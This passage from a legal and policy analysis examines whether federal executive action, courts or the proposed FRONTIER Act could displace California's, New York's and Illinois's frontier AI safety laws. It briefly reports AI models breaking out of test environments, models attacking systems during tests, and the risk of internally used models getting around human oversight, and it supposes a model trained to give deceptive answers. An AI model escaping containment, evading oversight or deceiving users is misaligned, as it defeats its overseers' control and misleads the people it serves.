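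States could make a more binding commitment through an interstate compact, a contract between states that can set up a joint agency. Most states belong to a compact that lets an insurer file a life insurance policy once for approval in every member state. Under a compact on AI, a joint agency could accept one registration and one incident report on behalf of every member, and could update shared definitions without waiting for each legislature. However, legislatures would first have to agree to give up some control. Congress would also have to consent if the compact increased the states' power at the federal government's expense, and opponents of state AI laws would probably argue that it did.

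*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) makes a more modest proposal, that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform financial regulators already use. New York's law suits this plan better than California's because it lets the office send both incident reports and summaries of internal risks to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include agencies in other states. Developers would still have to file separately in New York and Illinois, but emergency managers in Texas could learn about a dangerous model in a local data centre.

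## Whether the executive or the courts can stop the state laws

President Trump opposes state regulation of AI developers, but a president cannot repeal a state law. The Constitution ranks federal statutes, treaties and congressionally authorised regulations above state law. An executive order mostly instructs federal officials, who can sue a state, withhold some federal funding, or write rules where a statute gives them the power. To stop a state from enforcing its law, they need a court to find the law invalid.

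### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and, according to the text in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives officials five main jobs until Congress adopts one:

- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only responsibility is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy.
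- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that make developers disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
- Commerce must deny some broadband money to states with laws on that list, and other agencies must consider similar conditions for their own discretionary grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
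- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal consumer law preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

The order singles out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, but its instructions on compelled disclosure and on an FCC standard could easily cover SB 53.

The broadband money comes from a $42 billion programme that Congress created in 2021, and the condition covers only funds for purposes other than building networks. California could keep SB 53 and give up the money. It could also go to court, because an agency may attach a condition to a grant only if Congress has authorised the condition and made it clear enough for states to know what they are accepting. The broadband statute doesn't mention AI laws, so it is a weak basis for this condition. The order applies the condition only as far as federal law allows, so it may have little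 effect.

The FCC may also lack the power to preempt state AI laws. A bipartisan group of 23 attorneys general wrote to the commission in December 2025 to oppose preemption, according to Robinson+Cole's *State AG’s Oppose FCC’s Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI*. They argued, PYMNTS reported, that the commission can't preempt state law on a subject it has no power to regulate. A federal appeals court accepted that argument in 2019, when it threw out the FCC's attempt to bar state net neutrality rules because the commission had given up its own authority over the subject. Congress gave the FCC power over communications by wire and radio, and it isn't clear that this power covers language models.

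### The FTC's theory of accuracy

On 1 July 2026, almost four months after the order's deadline, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out how the commission gets from that ban to the preemption of state AI laws:

1. AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim to give accurate answers that serve the user's purpose.
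2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect such answers.
3. A company that steers its model towards some other objective without saying so deceives them.
4. Obeying a state law is no excuse for deception.
5. Federal law therefore overrides a state law to the extent that it requires such steering.

The proposal does not treat ordinary errors as deception in themselves. A company can avoid liability by telling users what its model aims to do, though a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

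Attorneys general from 20 states and the District of Columbia, including California, New York and Illinois, opposed the proposal in a comment filed by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026). They deny that consumers expect a neutral model, since developers shape outputs at every stage of training and consumers presumably expect products to obey the law. There is also a gap between the third step and the fifth, because if a company can cure the deception by disclosing what it does, it can obey both the state law and Section 5.

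A more basic reply is that a policy statement only announces how an agency intends to use its powers and isn't law. The attorneys general cite *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that a federal agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has delegated to it. The FTC concedes that its act does not expressly preempt any state law. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from a privacy group, makes the same objection to the executive order and adds that Congress has tried and failed to block state AI laws.

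The administration can plausibly respond that Section 5, which Congress passed, overrides the state laws, and that the FTC is only explaining how. The dispute then becomes what Section 5 means, which is for the courts to decide. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, had already argued in March that state consumer laws are valid unless they cannot coexist with the federal one. The Cato Institute shares the concern that some state AI laws restrict speech, but it still urged the FTC to show restraint about its own authority. By the end of November, the statement was still a proposal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

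### Implied preemption

Since no federal statute expressly bars these laws, a challenger would have to show that Congress implicitly displaced them. Courts recognise this when federal regulation leaves no room for state law on the subject, when a company can't obey both federal and state law, or when the state law seriously obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

Congress has hardly regulated frontier developers, so it has not occupied the field. A developer can also easily obey both SB 53 and Section 5, because SB 53 doesn't require any model to give a false answer and it punishes developers for misleading the public.

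The obstacle argument remains. Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to argue that a law like Colorado's makes undisclosed distortion more likely, even if it doesn't require any. A challenger could adapt this to SB 53, where the duty most vulnerable to this argument is the duty to follow a published framework. For example, a framework may promise filters that stop a model from explaining how to culture a pathogen. A user who asks for that explanation wants an accurate answer, but the company has an undisclosed reason not to give one, and the state can fine the company if it removes the filters.

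But SB 53 requires the company to publish the framework, so the reason isn't really undisclosed. The company also chose the filter, and users can tell when the model has refused. A secret safeguard would be a harder case. If a developer trained its model to answer such requests with a convincing protocol that doesn't work, that would be deceptive, even if sensible, and the FTC might object. But SB 53 wouldn't require the developer to promise this safeguard, and the developer could replace it with an open refusal. The federal government would also have trouble arguing that safety filters frustrate national policy when, as the attorneys general point out, it delayed the release of some models because of their hacking ability.

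A president's foreign policy can sometimes override state law without a new statute. In the leading case, *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the law interfered with the president's agreements with Germany and other European governments on compensation. Trump's order describes AI as a race with adversaries, which is a much less specific policy than those agreements. The argument that foreign policy overrides state AI disclosure laws would become serious if the United States and China agreed to exchange information about dangerous models confidentially, and California required developers to publish the same information.

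A valid federal disclosure rule would also change the analysis, because the interoperability provisions in California and New York could ease a conflict only over incident reports.

### The Commerce Clause after the pork case

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce even where Congress has passed no law, a rule called the dormant Commerce Clause. Trump relies on this rule in his order when he objects that state AI laws regulate beyond state borders.

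*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made that complaint much harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in cramped pens, wherever the farm was. Almost all the pork came from other states, and producers said the ban would raise their costs by 9.2 percent. They argued that a state law with such large effects elsewhere was almost automatically invalid. All nine justices rejected that rule, and the ban survived by five votes to four.

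A challenger can still win by showing that a law discriminates against companies from other states, but SB 53 treats all developers alike, and many of those it burdens are Californian. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court may also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Six justices in the pork case wanted to keep that test. But writing a framework and a few reports costs little. Even $5 million a year would be less than 1 percent of any large developer's revenue, a lighter burden than that on pork producers, who had to rebuild barns.

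A developer can obey the California, New York and Illinois laws at once, which weakens the executive order's objection to 50 different regimes. A court is unlikely to strike down a law because other states might later pass conflicting ones. It might be more willing to strike down the emergency orders in California's AB 1, because suspending a model would burden customers across the country far more than a report does.

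SB 53's one real weakness under the Commerce Clause is that its text has no territorial limit. A developer could train a frontier model in Texas, let only its own staff use it, and have no office or customers in California. Read literally, SB 53 would still require that developer to send Cal OES summaries of the risks from that internal use. The pork case involved sales inside California, and the Court did not approve of states directly regulating transactions entirely elsewhere. In 2015 the federal appeals court for California struck down part of a state law that gave artists a royalty when their work was resold, because it applied to sales outside the state.

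The internal-use summary is therefore the duty most open to this challenge, but a successful challenge would probably do little damage. A court could limit enforcement of California's law to developers with some connection to the state, which the best-known ones all have. New York wrote such a limit into its act. California's climate disclosure laws cover only companies that do business in the state, and a federal court dismissed the claim that they regulate too far beyond its borders, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins California Corporate Climate Risk Disclosure Law*.

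### Compelled disclosure and the First Amendment

The First Amendment is a greater danger to these laws because it limits a state's power to compel a company to speak, as well as its power to restrict speech. How strictly a court reviews a disclosure rule depends on what the company must disclose.

In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no legal fees" for unsuccessful cases to add that clients might still owe court costs. A state can make a company disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and isn't unduly burdensome. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to other rules on commercial speech, so the state must show that the rule directly advances a substantial interest without going much further than necessary. If the speech is not commercial, courts usually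 apply strict scrutiny. The state must then show that the rule is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses.

California has lost several of these cases. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a law that made pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, post a notice about state-funded abortions. The notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and abortion was a controversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, considered a law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. It held that the reports went beyond commercial speech and that the reporting requirement probably failed strict scrutiny.

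The most relevant ruling is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which a divided Ninth Circuit panel decided on 9 November 2026. It concerns two California climate disclosure laws. One requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and the other requires them to report the financial risks they face from climate change. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court allowed California to make companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court treated these disclosures as commercial speech, comparable to "product warnings in capital markets". But it held that the state probably could not require companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions or their own climate risks.

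Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains the difference. Past emissions are facts, whereas a climate-risk report requires a company to predict the future and judge how it should respond, on a politically contested subject. SB 53 imposes both kinds of duty.

| Duty under SB 53 | Closest ruling | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Basic product details in the transparency report | *Zauderer*: facts about the company's own services, allowed | Low |
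| Critical safety incident reports | *Sanchez*: a company's own emissions, allowed for now | Low |
| Frontier AI framework | *X Corp.*: reports on content rules, probably invalid | Moderate |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | *Sanchez*: climate-risk reports, probably invalid | High |

A developer challenging the summaries would argue that the likelihood of a model helping to cause mass deaths is a prediction on which experts disagree, and that California has made the developer discuss the subject in the state's terms. It could add that keeping a summary confidential doesn't solve the problem. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit also ruled against a California law that made websites assess the risks their features posed to children, and it applied strict scrutiny even though the state was to keep those assessments confidential.

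California's best answer is that SB 53 concerns the developer's own product. A company facing climate change has to guess at future laws, lawsuits and weather, but an AI developer can test its model. A result such as "the model helped novices complete four of six steps" is a finding, even if its implications are a matter of opinion. The statute doesn't require a developer to say that AI is dangerous, and a developer that considers the risk negligible can say so. In the pregnancy centre case, the Supreme Court also said that it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings. A court that accepted the comparison with those warnings might apply intermediate scrutiny to the published summaries, which accompany a product's release. The summaries of risk from internal use are harder to defend as commercial speech because nobody is buying the model.

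Even under intermediate scrutiny, California would need evidence. In *Sanchez*, the court relied on studies finding that mandatory reporting had cut companies' own emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. California had no relevant evidence that reporting on suppliers' emissions did the same, which was one reason it lost that part of the case. No comparable study exists for SB 53. The state could instead point to the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, which at least make the danger less hypothetical than when the law passed.

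The climate ruling may also push states towards stronger laws. One reason the risk reports failed was that California could have cut emissions by regulating them directly. By the same reasoning, a state that wants safer models should require safeguards and let developers say what they like about them. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have been less vulnerable to this argument than the milder law that replaced it, though the bill's disclosure rules would have had the same problem.

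None of this is settled. The panel decided only which claims were likely to succeed, and it left open whether the lenient *Zauderer* test applied to the emissions figures. Its ruling doesn't bind the courts that would hear cases against New York's and Illinois's laws. The federal appeals court for New York has generally applied *Zauderer* to a wider range of factual disclosures, so federal courts in New York could uphold a duty that those in California strike down.

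The Ninth Circuit may soon say more about AI in particular. xAI has sued to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data they train on. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as finding a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win but no likelihood of it, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed. The court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

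xAI wants the courts to limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent consumers from being deceived, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. If it succeeds, California would lose its easiest defence for much of SB 53, whose main purpose is to inform the public and the state about danger. If it loses, that would help the basic transparency report more than the risk summaries, because a list of data sources is much closer to plain fact than a forecast of catastrophe. xAI also argues that the law takes its trade secrets, a claim that would be weaker against SB 53 because developers may redact them.

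### The Colorado lawsuit

Colorado's 2024 AI Act is the only state AI law that the Justice Department is known to have challenged in court under the executive order. The act regulated systems that help decide who gets a mortgage, a university place or a job, and required the companies that make and use them to prevent discrimination. xAI sued on 9 April 2026. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI claimed that the act compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

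The federal government asked to join the case two weeks later. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) calls this the government's first move to invalidate a state AI law under the order. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's law violated equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races and sexes while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

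The court never ruled on these claims. On 27 April it approved an agreement that paused both the case and enforcement of the act. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the act with a narrower law based mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the change removed many of the act's safety and testing requirements.

Colorado's retreat shows that a lawsuit can help end a state law without a judgment, though the suit was not the only cause. Legislators had struggled with the act since it passed and had already postponed it. A state working group proposed a narrower version on 17 March, more than three weeks before xAI sued, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado’s AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026). The replacement may not end the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI 28 days after the state adopts final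 rules to ask for an injunction, and the FTC has said that the new law raises similar concerns to the old one.

The case is a poor guide to how SB 53 would fare in court. Colorado regulated decisions about individuals and told companies what outcomes to avoid, whereas SB 53 requires developers to describe how they handle the risk of mass harm. SB 53 also has nothing to do with race or sex, so the Justice Department could not reuse its equal protection argument. xAI's claims about compelled speech and interstate commerce would also apply to SB 53, but no court has tested them against either of Colorado's laws.

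As of early December 2026, no known lawsuit seeks to block SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The federal government could bring a preemption case by itself. It would probably need a developer as plaintiff for a First Amendment case, because the laws regulate the developers' speech. xAI is an obvious candidate because it has sued over two other state AI laws, though it has so far published the frameworks that SB 53 requires.

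Instead of suing first, a developer can wait until California seeks a penalty under SB 53 for a missing or misleading risk summary, then argue in its defence that the state had no right to demand one. The attorney general would then risk having a court strike down part of the statute, for a penalty of at most $1 million per violation.

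## What a federal statute would keep or replace

A valid federal statute could displace the state laws outright, which no executive order can do. Whether it did would depend on what Congress required of developers and, separately, what it barred states from requiring.

### Four designs

A moratorium with no federal duties for developers bars states from enforcing their AI laws, usually for a fixed number of years. Ceiling preemption gives developers federal duties and bars states from adding to them. Floor preemption sets federal duties as a minimum, replacing weaker state rules but keeping stricter ones. Congress can also impose federal duties and leave state law in place.

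Suppose Congress required developers to publish frameworks and to report serious incidents within ten days, but did not require audits. The table assumes that the moratorium or the ceiling would cover everything the three laws require on disclosure, reporting and audits.

| Design | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, no federal duties | Unenforceable, with nothing in its place | The same | The same |
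| Ceiling preemption | Federal duties replace it | Federal duties replace it, and the 72-hour deadline goes | Federal duties replace it, and the 72-hour deadline and the audit go |
| Floor preemption | The ten-day deadline replaces the 15-day one | The 72-hour deadline stays | The 72-hour deadline and the audit stay |
| Federal duties, no preemption | Stays in full | Stays in full | Stays in full |

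Developers would notice little difference between no preemption and floor preemption, because they would have to meet the strictest deadline under either, but the two designs differ in who could sue. A company that hid an incident for 20 days, for example, would miss both the federal deadline and California's. With no preemption, California's attorney general could sue under SB 53. Under floor preemption, the federal statute would displace California's weaker deadline, and the attorney general could sue only if Congress let states enforce the federal one.

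The effect of a ceiling depends on how Congress defines its subject. A ceiling on incident reporting alone would leave Illinois's audit requirement in place, while one on "AI development" could remove almost everything in the three laws.

### The moratoriums of 2025

In May 2025, the House voted 215 to 214 to pass President Trump's main budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, concluded that either version would have blocked most AI laws in any state it applied to. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Later that year, the White House tried to add a ban to the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders dropped it without a separate vote.

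In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argues that the proposed ban on state AI laws would have nullified SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they took effect and left Illinois without its audit law. But the ban that senators rejected 99–1 offered no federal protection in exchange, so the vote is poor evidence of how they would vote on a federal law that barred stricter state rules but imposed real duties of its own.

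### The White House framework and the June draft

On 20 March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework of recommendations for a national AI law. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* identifies seven priorities in it, including the protection of children. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. It would also bar states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. States could still enforce general child-protection laws.

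SB 53 regulates how companies develop models, so it would probably fall under such a rule. AI's interstate character is a good reason for Congress to write a national rule, but not for having no rule while Congress decides. The framework is not a bill, and states can ignore it until Congress acts on it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had drafted a broader bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, but had not formally introduced it when the law firm Manatt reviewed it. Manatt thought the bill was unlikely to advance in that form.

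Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, released a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft, meant to gather comments before formal introduction. Trahan and Obernolte never introduced it in that form. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the 269-page draft covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier AI. The part on frontier AI would have required frameworks, outside audits and whistleblower protections. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the draft would also have given CAISI, the federal testing centre, $100 million a year and a role close to that of a regulator.

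In exchange, the draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Trahan's office said the bar would displace California's law on training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Safety groups told Roll Call that the bar's practical effect would be wider. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

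### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It has six sponsors, three from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). One sponsor, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week.

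The bill keeps much of the state laws' structure but is stricter in most respects. The details below come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Subject | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| Content of frameworks | Mostly the company's choice | The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements |
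| Stolen weights or loss of control | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured | Reportable without any harm |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | Compliance audit in Illinois from 2028 | Yearly compliance audit, plus assessment of safeguards at the largest companies |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day |
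| Whistleblower rules | California and Illinois | None |
| Power to suspend a model | None | Secretary of Commerce |

**Coverage.** The bill uses the same compute threshold as the states, 10^26 operations, but defines large companies by their spending on AI rather than their revenue. A start-up that earned $60 million over three years and spent $1 billion on AI would be large under the bill, though its revenue is far below the states' threshold. A small laboratory owned by a high-revenue retailer would be large under state law, but not under the bill if the group had spent only $300 million on AI.

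A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This restriction is backwards if training keeps getting cheaper, because dangerous models could then fall below the thresholds, and only a new statute could cover them again.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as the states', but it usefully adds help with a "cyber weapon" to help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The state laws may not cover the earlier example of a gang that directs a model at every step of a deadly attack on a hospital network, because humans supervised the model. The bill would cover that attack if the model's contribution counted as help with a cyber weapon, a term the bill doesn't define.

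**Frameworks.** Large developers would have to publish a framework and follow it, as in the states. But within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would also have to set minimum requirements for what frameworks contain, and could use this power to stop companies from writing frameworks that promise almost nothing. It is less clear whether "minimum requirements" could include actual safeguards or only a minimum level of detail.

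The bill leaves out one subject on the states' list, the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. Developers would still have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The bill's rules against false statements are also narrower than California's, because they apply only to particular documents, such as transparency reports and registration statements. A chief executive who lied in an interview about how the company manages catastrophic risk could violate SB 53 without violating the federal bill.

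**Audits and assessments.** Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check that it had followed its framework. The rules resemble those in Illinois, which also let the developer restrict note-taking.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would face a much stronger check. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess whether its safeguards are good enough. The organisation would report to the government and the company simultaneously at least every six months.

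The standard is weak because safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would probably bring $100 billion of benefits but had a 10 percent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the verifier could approve the safeguards.

If the verifier recommended changes, the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about them. The verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was adequate. But the bill sets no penalty for refusing. Unless the danger was imminent, a company could tell the government every six months that it disagreed and continue without making the changes.

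**Incident reports.** Frontier developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm, and reads "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's break-ins are a less clear case, because its testers had told the models to attack and had wrongly connected them to the internet.

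State attorneys general could opt in to receive these reports and the summaries of internal risks. The Texas attorney general could then learn about a dangerous model in a local data centre; SB 53 doesn't provide for this.

The federal penalties would apply to every frontier developer, not only the large ones, and each day of noncompliance would count as a new violation. A company that failed to publish a required report for six months could owe about $180 million. The federal attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in. But a federal case would block or pause a state's case over the same violation, so an administration friendly to a developer could sue first and settle for a small amount.

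The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

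### What counts as a "new" obligation

The bill's preemption clause covers transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. On these subjects, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. States keep their general laws, rules for people who use or deploy AI, laws protecting minors, and rules for government purchases. The clause has no end date, unlike the bar in the June draft.

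The bill doesn't define "new", and its effect on all three state laws depends on what the word means. If it means "later than this act", SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would stay in force, but states could not go further. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, describes the bill as taking precedence over new state laws. If "new" means "additional to federal law", the bill would displace most of what the three laws require.

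The sponsors seem to have meant the second, broader reading. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the statutes the clause is "aimed at". A court might still give the summary little weight, because Congress votes on the text of the bill. A state would certainly point out that the sponsors could have left out the word "new" if they wanted to displace existing laws. The broader reading is somewhat more likely, but it is a poor idea to make the survival of three states' laws depend on how a court reads one word.

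That reading would also create a gap, because the clause would apply as soon as the act became law, while developers would have up to a year before they needed a federal framework. If the act became law on 1 March 2027, SB 53's framework duty could end that day and the federal one might not begin until 1 March 2028. The federal channel for incident reports might not open until late August. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal duties take effect.

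Smaller developers could permanently have no framework duty under either state or federal law, because the clause protects anyone who builds an AI model but only large developers would need a federal framework. The retailer's laboratory, for example, would lose its state duty without gaining a federal one. SB 53's whistleblower rules would probably survive, since protecting employees from retaliation isn't one of the three listed subjects.

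### Three tests of the clause

The clause's second subject clearly covers Illinois's audit duty. If "new" means additional, the clause would eliminate the duty, although a very similar federal audit would replace it. If "new" means later, the answer depends on whether a court uses July 2026, when Illinois passed its law, or 2028, when companies must first hire an auditor. If Congress acted in 2027, Illinois could argue that its law came first, and a developer could argue that the obligation didn't yet exist.

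New York and Illinois have already enacted a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. On the broader reading, the states would lose their own reports, but the federal deadline is the same and their attorneys general could opt in to receive copies. The states would lose little information, although Illinois's emergency agency and New York's new AI office would have no right of their own to the reports.

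California is a harder case under the narrower reading. Suppose that, after the act passed, the state cut its reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. The state could argue that the duty to report already existed and only the timing had changed. The developer has the better argument, that the shorter deadline is a new requirement, because a company that reported on the tenth day would break the new rule but not the old one.

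Most surprisingly, the clause doesn't mention a state power to suspend training, like the one in California's AB 1, because that power isn't transparency, auditing or incident reporting. Suspending training would burden a developer far more than any reporting requirement. Under the federal bill, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Secretary's emergency orders. That limit doesn't bind states, but a developer could still argue that a state order obstructed the federal scheme.

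California might therefore keep the power to stop a model while losing much of the information it needs to use that power well. The clause would bar AB 1's embedded evaluators and 24-hour incident reports on either reading of "new", because California hasn't passed them yet. Cal OES would have to rely on whatever the state's attorney general received from the federal government.

### Trahan's proposal for a floor

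Trahan changed her position on preemption. Broadband Breakfast reports that a new summary from her office on 19 November called for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal bill. The Center for American Progress had recommended a federal floor a year earlier.

Trahan is also strengthening the bill's duties. In her 1 December essay, she writes that the updated bill would put independent evaluators inside the largest laboratories and require reports of near misses. It would also let the government order specific corrections, or pause a model, when a developer fails to reduce catastrophic risk adequately. These powers would fix a weakness in the July bill, which lets a company ignore its verifier.

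A federal floor requires someone to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one, which is easy only when the two differ in one respect. Suppose a federal law requires incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly audit. One state requires reports within 24 hours but no audit. Another allows 15 days but places evaluators inside the company all year. A court that compared whole laws would have to weigh reporting speed against auditing, and there is no sensible way to do that. It might strike down the first state's 24-hour deadline because that state's law doesn't require an audit.

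Comparing the laws provision by provision avoids most of this. The first state would keep its 24-hour deadline, and the federal audit would apply there too. The second would keep its evaluators, but the federal 72-hour deadline would replace its 15-day deadline. Federal medical privacy rules have worked roughly this way for over two decades. State privacy provisions remain in force if they are "more stringent", and a regulation defines that term for different kinds of provision.

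The drawback is that developers would face the strictest version of every rule, which supporters of a ceiling want to prevent. Some individual provisions are also hard to rank by how protective they are. A state might require companies to publish incident reports that federal law keeps confidential. Publication would help researchers and the public, but it could also show attackers how to repeat the incident, so supporters of either rule could call it more protective.

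Much would depend on who compared the state laws with the federal one. The Commerce Department works for a president who wants fewer state AI laws, and might find very few of them more protective. Courts are more independent but slow, and a developer might ignore a disputed state rule for years while a case continued. Congress could reduce the problem by keeping a state law in force until a court found it weaker, and by listing provisions that clearly count as more protective, such as shorter deadlines, lower thresholds and additional audits.

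### After the November elections

Democrats are due to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Trahan treats the election result as a mandate for AI rules, citing exit polls and local votes on data centres. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) are more cautious in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, writing that AI was rarely the main campaign issue and that the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported that the party is planning many bills on AI and data centres, which will compete for time in Congress.

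None of the bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan lists no action on H.R. 9925 since the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so Trahan will have to introduce her new version as a new bill.

Until his term ends in January 2029, President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Unless the Senate changes its rules, most bills also need 60 votes there to end debate.

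Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued in June that displacing state laws would take a bipartisan compromise even with the whole federal government involved. The elections have strengthened that argument. Trump wants to limit state AI laws but can no longer get a statute that does so without Democratic votes. Democrats, who want stronger federal duties, need either his signature or the votes of many Republicans. The obvious bargain is to bar states from exceeding federal requirements, perhaps for only a few years, in exchange for strict federal duties.

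This president is much less likely to accept a federal floor, because it would leave in place the strict state laws that his executive order targets. But Democrats who like those laws have little reason to accept a bad deal, because if Congress passes nothing, SB 53 stays in force and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January as planned.

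## Where AI companies and their opponents stand

A company can support a state's AI law, prefer a federal law, or want Congress to preempt the state's law without holding the other two views. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed Illinois's SB 315, and both would prefer a federal law. But OpenAI has asked Congress to preempt state laws on frontier safety, while Anthropic has only accepted that a federal standard could replace them.

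### Six companies' positions

In the table, "unclear" means that the company's known statements don't answer the question. It doesn't mean that the company is neutral.

| Company | Supports the state laws? | Prefers a federal law? | Wants state laws preempted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes: SB 53 (September 2025) and SB 315 (May 2026) | Yes (September 2025) | Would accept it with a federal transparency standard (June 2025) |
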